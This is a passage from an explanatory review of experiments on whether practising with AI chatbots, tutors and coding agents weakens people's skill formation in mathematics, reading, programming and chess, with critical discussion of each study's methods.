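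| Final three problems, without AI | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice alone | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% | 1% |

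The first experiment produced the largest gap, but that gap is also the least reliable. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the AI, though, could reach three by copying its answers. Including those who failed an attention check, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people who practised alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI.

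If the two groups started out alike, about 44 people who would have failed without help stayed in the AI group. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 AI users averaged about 75%, and the gap came entirely from how the researchers dropped people. If the 44 solved 30% of the problems, the others averaged about 65%, and roughly half of the gap would remain after accounting for the dropped people.

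In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the practice began and dropped those who got all three wrong. Nobody had seen the AI at that point, and each group lost 41 people. The researchers also gave the people without AI a sidebar with the solutions to the easy problems and removed it before the test, so that both groups went through the same disruption. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which is about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. It was about as large (78% against 85%) among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping also shrank and could easily be due to chance.

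In the reading experiment, the researchers dropped 18% of the AI users and 14% of the others. When they also removed the two AI users with the lowest scores, to make the groups equal in size, the gap was still 11 points. Another flaw in the comparison, though probably a small one, is that only the people without AI saw test-taking tips, such as eliminating wrong answers, while they practised.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

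At the end of the second experiment, the people who had used AI reported how they had mainly used it. The easy-problem scores in this table are derived from the changes that Liu and colleagues report.

| Main use of GPT-5 | Share of AI users | Easy problems solved before practice | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 27% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
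| Not at all | 12% | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| (Practised alone) | | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The people who did worse on the test were those who had asked the AI for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had practised alone. Because participants chose how to use the AI, this gap may reflect differences between the people who chose answers and those who chose hints, rather than the effect of the help itself.

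The 37 people who had access to the AI but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the people without access. They can't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use, so they were probably keener or more able than three easy problems could show. The people who asked for answers scored 12 points below those without access. Differences between the kinds of people in each row could produce a gap of that size even if the answers did no harm.

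Random assignment supports only the average loss of 6 points across everyone who had access. If the AI made no difference to the people who asked for hints or ignored it, the other 61% lost about 10 points on average (6 / 0.61). That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

### Missed practice or lost ability?

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, scores among people who asked the AI for answers fell from 76% to 65%, but the final problems were harder. Two of the three needed more than one step, while the early ones needed only one. Liu and colleagues write that AI assistance "impairs" independent performance, which suggests that people left the experiment less able than they entered it, but the fall in scores doesn't establish that. Many AI users had worked through few or none of the eleven earlier problems. People who practised alone had just worked through all eleven and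 seen corrections, which is presumably why they kept up their scores on the harder ones.

None of the three experiments included a group that spent the practice time on something unrelated, such as watching a film. The AI users would do as well as this group if the AI had only displaced practice, and worse if it had also done some harm of its own. Liu and colleagues concede that "at minimum" their findings show that AI displaces practice. The evidence on skill supports nothing stronger, so it shows weaker skill formation rather than deskilling.

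Even the 6 points may overstate the difference in skill. In the second experiment, people without AI were urged to use pen and paper and take their time, while AI users were invited to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Some AI users may have had no paper at hand when the AI sidebar disappeared, which makes a calculation such as (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) much harder. Everyone had also seen the first of the three final problems during practice, so people who had worked it out themselves minutes earlier may have just remembered the solution.

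The researchers tested everyone straight after practice, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the gap would last for hours or days. A person used to copying may need a few problems to get used to working alone again, and a three-problem test is too short to allow for that.

The evidence that AI makes people give up is even weaker. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But there was no penalty for skipping either, and people who don't know how to start a question have more reason to skip it. In the first experiment, the selection problem affects the skip rates as well as the scores. The second experiment found no clear difference in skip rates. In the reading experiment, AI users skipped 8% of 255 questions, or about 20, and the researchers counted any answer given in under five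 seconds as a skip.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for reduced persistence. People who have received answers in seconds may find ordinary effort slow, or people who never work alone may not find out what they can do. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiments did not test them.

### An open chatbot and a guided tutor in Turkish classrooms

School students facing an exam have more reason to learn mathematics than adults who earn a flat fee, but Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a loss among them too. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a chatbot that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, others with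 a guided tutor, and a third group without AI. Both tools ran on GPT-4. The tutor was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. The students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had never had AI, those who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutor scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the open chatbot as a "crutch".

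The 17% loss is relative to a low average score. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the loss to an effect size of −0.19, using a standard deviation of 27.7 points out of 100. The loss is therefore about 5 points (0.19 × 27.7), which implies that students who practised alone averaged about 31. The effect size is almost identical to the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. For the tutor, Contractor and Reyes calculate an effect size of −0.01.

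In Liu and colleagues' comparison of hints and answers, the students who used hints had chosen them. Bastani and colleagues' trial partly addresses this problem by assigning the tools at random, and students who could get only hints still did not fall behind. But the tutor also differed from the open chatbot in that teachers had designed its hints, so withholding the answer may not be the only thing that helped.

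The tutor prevented a loss in exam performance, but its users did not do significantly better in the exam despite doing far better in practice, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. A school that judged the two tools by students' practice work would have thought both were successful. Students could be misled in the same way, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. This affects control as well as skill, because someone who decides to rely on an AI while studying needs some idea of how it may harm their learning, and good marks on assisted work hide that harm.

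### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment had the opposite result. In the spring of 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the students, chosen at random, could use any AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens. The others could use a search engine, Wikipedia and the library's website. Everyone received the same introductory text. They all then took a short multiple-choice test without help. A week later, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

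| Questions answered correctly, without AI | Studied without AI | Gain from access to AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after studying | 56.3% | 6.7 points | 0.27 |
| One week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points | 0.27 |

These figures come from the paper's July 2026 version. In March, Contractor and Reyes had reported an immediate gain of 0.25 standard deviations among 210 students. The two versions describe the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. The test results are nearly the same in both versions, but the essay results differ. In the March version, graders rated the AI group's first essays as better, while in July the difference was small and could be due to chance. In the second essays, which everyone wrote alone, the AI group scored higher on style and relevance to the question, but not clearly higher on accuracy, evidence or organisation.

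About a third of the students with access to a ChatGPT account never used it. If access affected only those who did, their immediate gain was about 10 points.

Some of the immediate gain may be cheating. About 17% of the students with AI access broke the rules, by their own or their supervisors' account, compared with 5% of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the gain on the first test. Cheating cannot easily explain the gain a week later, when students faced new questions. Few had studied in between, and none had known a second test was coming.

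Students who had studied without the AI also overestimated how much it would have helped them. They guessed that it would have raised their later score by 25 points, while those who had used it guessed about 4, close to the true figure of 5.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The most convincing explanation is that the AI took over different parts of the work in the two studies. In the fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues tested the same skill that people had practised, and copying an answer replaced the practice. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and concepts, while students who delegated work to the AI mostly had it do the writing. Students with access to the AI spent a smaller share of their time drafting and taking notes and a larger share reading and searching.

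The Middlebury students who delegated most fit this account. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the ChatGPT conversations into "automation", where the AI did the work for the student, and "augmentation", where it explained things or commented on the student's own writing. These categories correspond roughly to delegation and assistance.

| Effect size compared with students without AI | Test, immediately | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay written alone a week later |
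|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation users | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation users | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Automation users handed in much better essays while they had the AI, but the advantage disappeared without it. They did no worse on the knowledge tests than students who had studied alone, and may have done slightly better. This suggests that delegation does not always reduce learning, although people who asked for answers in the fraction experiment did fall behind.

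Contractor and Reyes emphasise that the gains lasted for augmentation users and faded for automation users. The results fit that pattern, but the groups are small, and they overlap because students who did both are counted in each. The difference between 0.29 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance. The students also sorted themselves into these groups, as students did with the hints and answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

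Time also matters. Both groups at Middlebury spent nearly all 35 minutes on the task, so students who saved time on drafting spent it on the topic. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that AI raises learning in general, because a student at home may use it to finish early. Liu and colleagues' participants had good reason to finish early, since they earned the same fee however well they did. At Middlebury, every correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with thirty prizes of $100. Incentives like this, combined with feedback, made people more careful with a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and they may have made the Middlebury students study harder too.

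The learners also differed. Middlebury is a selective college, and most of its students already used AI. The quarter of students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing, and the rest gained more. These subgroups are too small for firm conclusions, but if weaker students benefit less, a trial at an ordinary school would show a smaller gain.

No experiment has varied all these things separately. Tsipursky compares the Turkish students with office workers who seem to have learned from an AI, and offers the hypothesis that copying a complete solution may bypass the practice an exercise is meant to provide. A direct test would give everyone the same task and the same time, and randomly vary whether the AI offers answers, explanations or nothing. It would then test people on both the part of the work the AI had taken over and a part it had not.

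In trials, students who practise with an AI usually do no worse when tested without it. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments in which students learned with or without an AI and then took a test alone. They added four estimates from their own experiment and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The open chatbot in Turkey produced the only sizeable loss, and five other estimates were slightly negative, between −0.07 and −0.01. The collection leaves out adults recruited online, such as Liu and colleagues' participants, and workers, such as the software engineers who scored lower after learning a new programming library with an AI. It also combines lessons in dentistry, physics and English that used very different tools, so the average is a poor guide to what any one student should expect.

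### Tutors that hold back the answer

If copying answers causes the loss, an AI that doesn't give them is an obvious remedy. Three of the experiments in Contractor and Reyes's collection compared an open AI with a guided one. The first is Bastani and colleagues' trial. In the second, by Hou and colleagues, 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering, some of them using a structured method for prompting the AI. In the third, Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris, or with no AI.

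| Effect on a later test without AI, compared with no AI | Open AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, school mathematics | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Hou and colleagues, construction engineering | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Bassner and colleagues, programming | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Guidance helped in two of the three studies. The very large effect in construction engineering comes from groups of only about thirty people, and the guidance there covered how students should question the AI, not what it could reveal. In Munich, students with either the open chatbot or the tutor did better on the exercise than those without AI, but learned no more. The open chatbot did no measurable harm there that the tutor could have prevented.

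Making students work alone first is another form of guidance, similar to asking doctors for a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Fischer and colleagues tried it in Berlin with 334 students who read two passages from an economics textbook. An AI tutor available from the start raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations. When students had to read for ten minutes before they could use it, the gain was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. The delay did not clearly help, and students may have missed some useful explanations because of it.

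The largest trial of a guided tutor took place in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Some classes continued as usual, while others used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, the classes that used Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. Google DeepMind helped run this trial of its own company's product, although the researchers preregistered it. Because the trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons, it shows that a guided tutor can add to teaching, but not whether an unrestricted chatbot would have helped as much.

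In all these trials, the researchers or teachers chose which AI the students had. At home, a student who tires of hints can open another chatbot and ask for the answer. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect tutors that respond with questions to help only "at the margins". They told participants in their second experiment that they could ask GPT-5 for hints, answers or solutions, and three-fifths mainly asked for answers. But these participants had nothing to gain from learning fractions, and a student who expects to sit an exam without AI has a better reason to ask for a hint.

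## Programmers who learn a new library with an AI

Programmers keep having to learn new *libraries*, which are collections of ready-made code for a particular purpose. They usually learn a library by using it for a task, but an AI can now do that task for them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using an AI affects what programmers learn about a new library. They recruited 52 people who wrote code in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Anthropic's summary calls the participants "mostly junior", but 29 of them had been coding for seven years or more. Because all of them were new to Trio, the trial is about how people form new skills, not whether they lose existing ones.

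### Two tasks and a quiz

After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. The instructions explained the necessary Trio concepts, and everyone could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and would write a complete solution if asked. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also asked them to work as fast as possible. Participants received a flat fee of $150.

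The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants could not use AI for it. They had to explain concepts, say what code does and find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, because syntax errors are easy to fix with a search or an AI query. They had participants record their screens, partly to catch cheating. In two early pilots on another recruitment platform, 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

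Participants who had used the AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, an effect size of 0.738. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a difference of 17%, meaning percentage points, but they also report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4%. In a chart in Anthropic's summary, the group without AI is at about 65%, which fits the smaller figure, so the true gap is probably about 15 percentage points. The uncertainty from the small sample matters more than this discrepancy. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points out of 27, so the loss could be slight or very large.

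The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several people spent a long time composing questions for the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total. The comparison probably understates the time saved, though, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Tools have also improved since GPT-4o. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks developers probably save more time with the tools of early 2026 than with earlier ones. It could not measure this reliably, partly because more and more developers declined to join an experiment that would make them work without AI.

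### Learning from errors

The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the extra debugging practice people got without AI. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to resolve them alone. People could learn about Trio directly from some of these errors. For example, calling certain Trio functions only prepares a piece of work, which does not run until the programmer adds "await". Someone who forgets it sees a warning and has to find out why, and the quiz covered this point. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how many errors people met, and they had not planned the breakdown by question type.

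Debugging is also the skill that a programmer most needs when an AI writes the code. Automated tests catch many mistakes, but only in situations that someone thought to test. Suppose an AI writes a program that should fetch a hundred records at the same time but instead fetches them one at a time. Every record arrives and every test passes, yet the program may be many times slower than it should be. To spot the mistake, a programmer has to know how Trio starts its tasks. If she doesn't, she can't tell that she should reject the code, so being free to reject it doesn't give her control.

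An AI can also look for errors, and newer models will find many that GPT-4o would miss. The programmer's own skill then matters mainly for the errors the AI misses, which are likely to be harder than those in a quiz. Bainbridge's plant operators were in a similar position because they had to take over just when the automatic system could not handle the situation.

### Six ways of using the assistant

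Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
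| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The average, weighted by group size, was 33% for the 12 people in the top three rows and 69% for the 12 in the bottom three, which is about what people without AI averaged. Taken at face value, this means the AI did no harm to people who used it to understand the code, and the entire loss came from the others.

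But participants chose their own pattern, just as Liu and colleagues' participants chose between hints and answers, so the high scorers may have been more capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The people who kept asking the AI to debug were the slowest and scored the lowest, which suggests they were struggling from the start and turned to the AI for that reason. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore classes the trial as one that randomises access to AI but only observes how people use it. Anthropic's summary also says the analysis of patterns does not establish a causal link.

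Even so, two of the patterns are useful to compare because both began with the AI writing the code. The two people who then asked about the reasons for the code turned delegation into assistance, and they took only four and a half minutes longer than the people who delegated everything. A larger trial that randomly assigned some people to ask such questions could show whether the extra minutes lead to that much more learning.

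Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it did not seem to help. The nine participants who did this took longer than those who pasted and scored about the same.

Several people in the AI group regretted how they had worked. One felt "lazy", and another said the time limit had left less room than usual for understanding the library. The instruction to hurry may therefore have made people delegate more than they would in jobs without tight deadlines. The flat fee also gave them little reason to learn, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

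The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) offers a little evidence on this. In that study, 29 students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for 26 students without AI, but remembered less of the content afterwards. The gap in memory was the same size 48 hours later. By then, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. Two days is still too short to show how programmers' skills change over years of practice.

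### Code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin studied a chat assistant. They expected a coding agent, which edits the files itself, to harm learning more because it requires even less participation. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 54 computer science students in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They measured whether the students understood their own program, which is narrower than learning a skill they could use elsewhere.

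The students had 50 minutes to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Half of them, chosen at random, had an agent that changed their code directly. The others had a chatbot that explained syntax and gave generic snippets of a few lines, but refused to do the project for them. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students then answered questions about their code and could see only the extracts included in the questions.

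| Question about the student's own code | Correct after using the agent | Correct after using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the page if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between the two snippets would give 50%, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. This is striking but not very important, because a programmer can normally look the code up. Not knowing what a part of the code is for is more serious. The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which was the question closest to actual maintenance work, but that question may have been too easy.

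Next, everyone had to add three features to their page with only the chatbot to help. After adjustment for background knowledge, the agent users did about 4 percentage points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. They started from more complete code, which may have made up for understanding it less. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the better start raised scores by about 18 points and the weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. These two estimates are less reliable than the overall comparison, because able students probably understand their code better and extend it better, whatever tool they use.

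The students preferred the agent even though they knew they were giving up some understanding by using it. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups, students who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher on the questions. One chatbot user asked what the point of learning all this was "when the AI can build it out for you".

Agent users who approved the changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing their next request. Those who approved file by file had also done better on a quiz before the experiment, so reviewing the changes may not explain their higher score. They still scored below the chatbot users' average of about 84%.

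Agents may also change what people check. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, recorded 11 people who used a chat assistant in one session and an agent in another. They checked changes by reading the code when they used the chat assistant, but by trying out the running program when they used the agent. Anyone who checks by running the program will learn what it does but not how it works, which would fit the results of Balepur and colleagues' students. They would also miss faults that don't show on the screen, such as security holes.

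A working program does not show that its author understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used an AI agent to add features to unfamiliar software. For eight of them, test results matched their ability to explain the solution. One of the other two passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well.

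### Finding errors in one's own code, an AI's and a stranger's

Programmers have always worked on code that somebody else wrote, so a fair test should also compare AI-written code with a stranger's. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, made this comparison with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chat assistant, and for a third program read only the description. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

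Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They therefore understood the code they produced with the AI fairly well, but less well than if they had written it themselves.

Participants wrote a program about ten minutes faster with the AI (14.5 minutes instead of 24.7) but took half a minute longer to search it for errors. They also missed about one extra error for every three programs (0.085 × 4 = 0.34). A missed error hardly matters in a hobby project, but in software for a hospital or a bank it could far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

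These were single-function programs, and participants searched them for errors in the same session. They said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Such memory fades, so the advantage of having written the code might shrink after a few months. But it might grow in a large system, because the programmer would also remember why the parts fit together. Some participants expected the gap to widen with larger tasks, but the experiment didn't test any.

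### Cognitive debt

One programmer's poor understanding need not matter if a colleague understands the code. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, considers the case where nobody does. Software engineers call the extra work that hurried, messy code causes later *technical debt*. Storey uses *cognitive debt* for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. (In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the phrase refers to an individual's reduced mental engagement.) Even if the code is clean and passes its tests, the team has trouble changing it later because nobody can predict what a change will do.

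Storey's example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking their product in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She lists warning signs for other teams, such as developers reluctant to change parts of a system and newcomers who take unusually long to learn it.

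The example illustrates cognitive debt but doesn't show how much of it AI causes, since student teams lost track of their own designs long before AI. Storey accepts that the problem is old and that no single person ever understood all of a large system. But she argues that writing code by hand forces people to build at least a partial understanding of the system, and that an AI can produce code faster than a team can form one. The experiments by Balepur, Oertel and their colleagues support the claim about writing code by hand for individuals. They did not include teams, where code review and conversation could fill some of the gaps in each person's understanding.

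Evidence on teams comes mostly from practitioners' own accounts. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, largely blog posts and articles by software engineers. One describes a fault that would take ten minutes to fix if someone understood the system and four hours if nobody did. Such accounts can show what can go wrong, but not how often. Many were also responses to a post by Storey that had popularised the term "cognitive debt", so they are not independent of one another.

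Tavantzis and colleagues define the debt as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. By that definition, a team can safely delegate a prototype it will throw away next week. Some of the engineers recommend this, while keeping payments, logins and data deletion under close human control. Others limit each change to what a person can review in one sitting. One suggests typing out an agent's code by hand to build "muscle memory", but the retyping in Shen and Tamkin's trial gives little reason to expect this to work.

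Another proposal is a *comprehension gate*, which lets code go into use only once a developer can explain what it does, how it could fail and why the team chose that approach. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. Such a gate would require everyone to do what the two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did by choice. The review includes engineers' recommendations for these gates but no trials of them, and a developer in a hurry could ask another AI for the answers.

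## Months and years of practice with AI in chess, mathematics and competitive programming

Most removal tests, including those by Liu and colleagues, last only a single session, so they cannot show whether a small loss grows over months of practice, or whether learners notice it and change how they use the AI. People practise chess, mathematics and contest programming for much longer, and the websites they use keep records.

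### Twelve weeks with a button that reveals the best move

In an experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, 216 members of chess clubs trained online at home for twelve weeks. All had already trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they received $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

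All the students played against a chess program set to their own level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's description of the platform, explains that at critical positions students were alerted that there was a best move to find, without being shown it. After the student moved, the program either confirmed the choice or showed the missed move and explained it. Both groups trained with this AI help, and the only difference was that one group, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move on request.

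Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students without the button improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. The gap remained in tests some weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. Both groups learned more than club members who stayed out of the study, though people who sign up for extra training may be more motivated. Students with the button still got better at chess, but more slowly, so this is weaker skill formation rather than deskilling.

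Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made the training less rewarding. If students learned the same amount from every game, playing 24% fewer would reduce a 64% gain to about 49% (64 × 0.76). That would account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and the rest would come from students with the button learning less per game.

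The loss came mostly from requests for help on positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Help with very easy or very difficult positions made little difference. This pattern fits the idea that people learn most from problems they can just about solve, but it is weaker evidence than the overall gap because students chose when to ask for help.

### Knowing the cost and pressing anyway

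In the first week, students with the button pressed it about five times a game. By the twelfth week they pressed it about eleven times, or once every three to four moves. The button improved their results in training games at first, but the students without it eventually caught up even there.

They knew what they were doing. One told the researchers that using the button "won't win me games against humans later on". But a single press solves the problem on the board at once, and it does little harm because it removes only one exercise out of thousands. A student can press the button hundreds of times and end up with a result she would have refused at the start. Telling her that the help harms learning adds little, because she already knows this and takes the help anyway.

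*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models junior researchers who choose between a quick project and a longer, more valuable one. If quick rewards are tempting and resisting them takes effort, access to AI can lower a researcher's welfare even if she never uses it. Economists usually assume the opposite, that an extra option cannot leave people worse off because they can ignore it. Access to AI can also push her towards the quick project, but in some cases in the model it leads researchers to learn more.

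The chess researchers asked students who could press a button for tips what kind of training they would want in future. The most popular answer was "no tips", though only 40% chose it. Glessmer reads this as a wish to escape the temptation, but some students may have found the tips annoying. Some may also have pressed the button deliberately to climb the platform's leaderboard, which ranked students partly on performance.

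Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost much less from having the button, although they still lost something. Poulidis treats those hours as a measure of motivation. The extra hours could also have protected students directly, because someone who plays a lot elsewhere gets plenty of practice without the button. Stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones.

Because chance decided who got the button, differences between the kinds of people who like AI help cannot explain the average loss.

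### Word problems and graph problems

The chess students used a tool built for an experiment, whereas Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the effects of ordinary AI use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. ALEKS cannot detect whether a student has a chatbot open in another window, so the researchers inferred AI use by comparing two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is harder to hand over because she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

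If students use AI, their time on word problems should fall relative to their time on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anything that affects both types equally, such as weaker students joining or a change to the website, does not affect the comparison.

| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, by the third quarter of 2025 | 95% confidence interval |
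|---|---|---|
| College | −26.9% | −34% to −19% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37% to −25% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −15% to −3% |
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −9% to +7% |

Time on graph problems stayed about the same, so a word problem that used to take a college student ten minutes would now take a little over seven. Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems, so the true drop may be larger. The youngest pupils, who do the least work unsupervised, show no clear change.

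Students might have become quicker at word problems for some other reason, such as better teaching. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at an ALEKS placement test that American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some students take it at a supervised test centre, and others take it remotely and unsupervised.

| Change on word problems relative to graph problems | Unsupervised test | Supervised test |
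|---|---|---|
| Time per question | −11.6% | about 0 |
| Odds of a correct answer | +85% | −25% |

The gain in speed disappeared under supervision, whereas a general improvement would have appeared in both settings. This is good evidence that students were getting outside help when they could, and the timing suggests that the help came from AI.

The bottom row, on what students knew, uses only questions that ALEKS picked at random, because the platform normally adapts questions to each student's ability. The supervised figure is based on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. If 60% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 53%. A college looking only at unsupervised results would have concluded that its students had become much better at word problems.

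The platform randomised the questions but not students' use of AI. Two separate causes could therefore explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI predicts both. Using AI during an unsupervised test raises the score however much a student has learned. Supervised scores could meanwhile have fallen because, say, later students were weaker readers, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The evidence for the fall also depends on how it is modelled. When the researchers modelled it as a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, it came to 18% and could have been due to chance.

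The study times and the test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried went on to do badly on the tests. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

The design never compares AI users with non-users, so the results cannot arise merely because weaker or lazier students use more AI. It also means that the results are averages over all students, including those who never opened a chatbot, so any loss among heavy users would be larger than 25%.

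### Programmers who compete without AI

Competitive programmers solve short, difficult problems under time limits. Many train on Codeforces, a website where anyone can practise and enter rated contests from home. Codeforces has banned AI during contests since September 2024 but cannot check whether people comply. Two prestigious competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school pupils, hold supervised finals where contestants cannot use AI.

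Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users, of whom 2,480 had reached one of these finals. The site does not record AI use, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts overall, and fewer quick retries after a failure. AI-written code often passes at once, and if it fails, the person who submitted it may struggle to fix code they didn't write.

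Good programmers also need few attempts, so Yao checked whether skill explained this style. Before AI was available, higher-rated users had, if anything, slightly less of it than others. Newer users practise in this style more than those who joined before 2019, but the link to AI is doubtful. The change does not begin when ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out, and it is largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was least likely to supply a correct answer.

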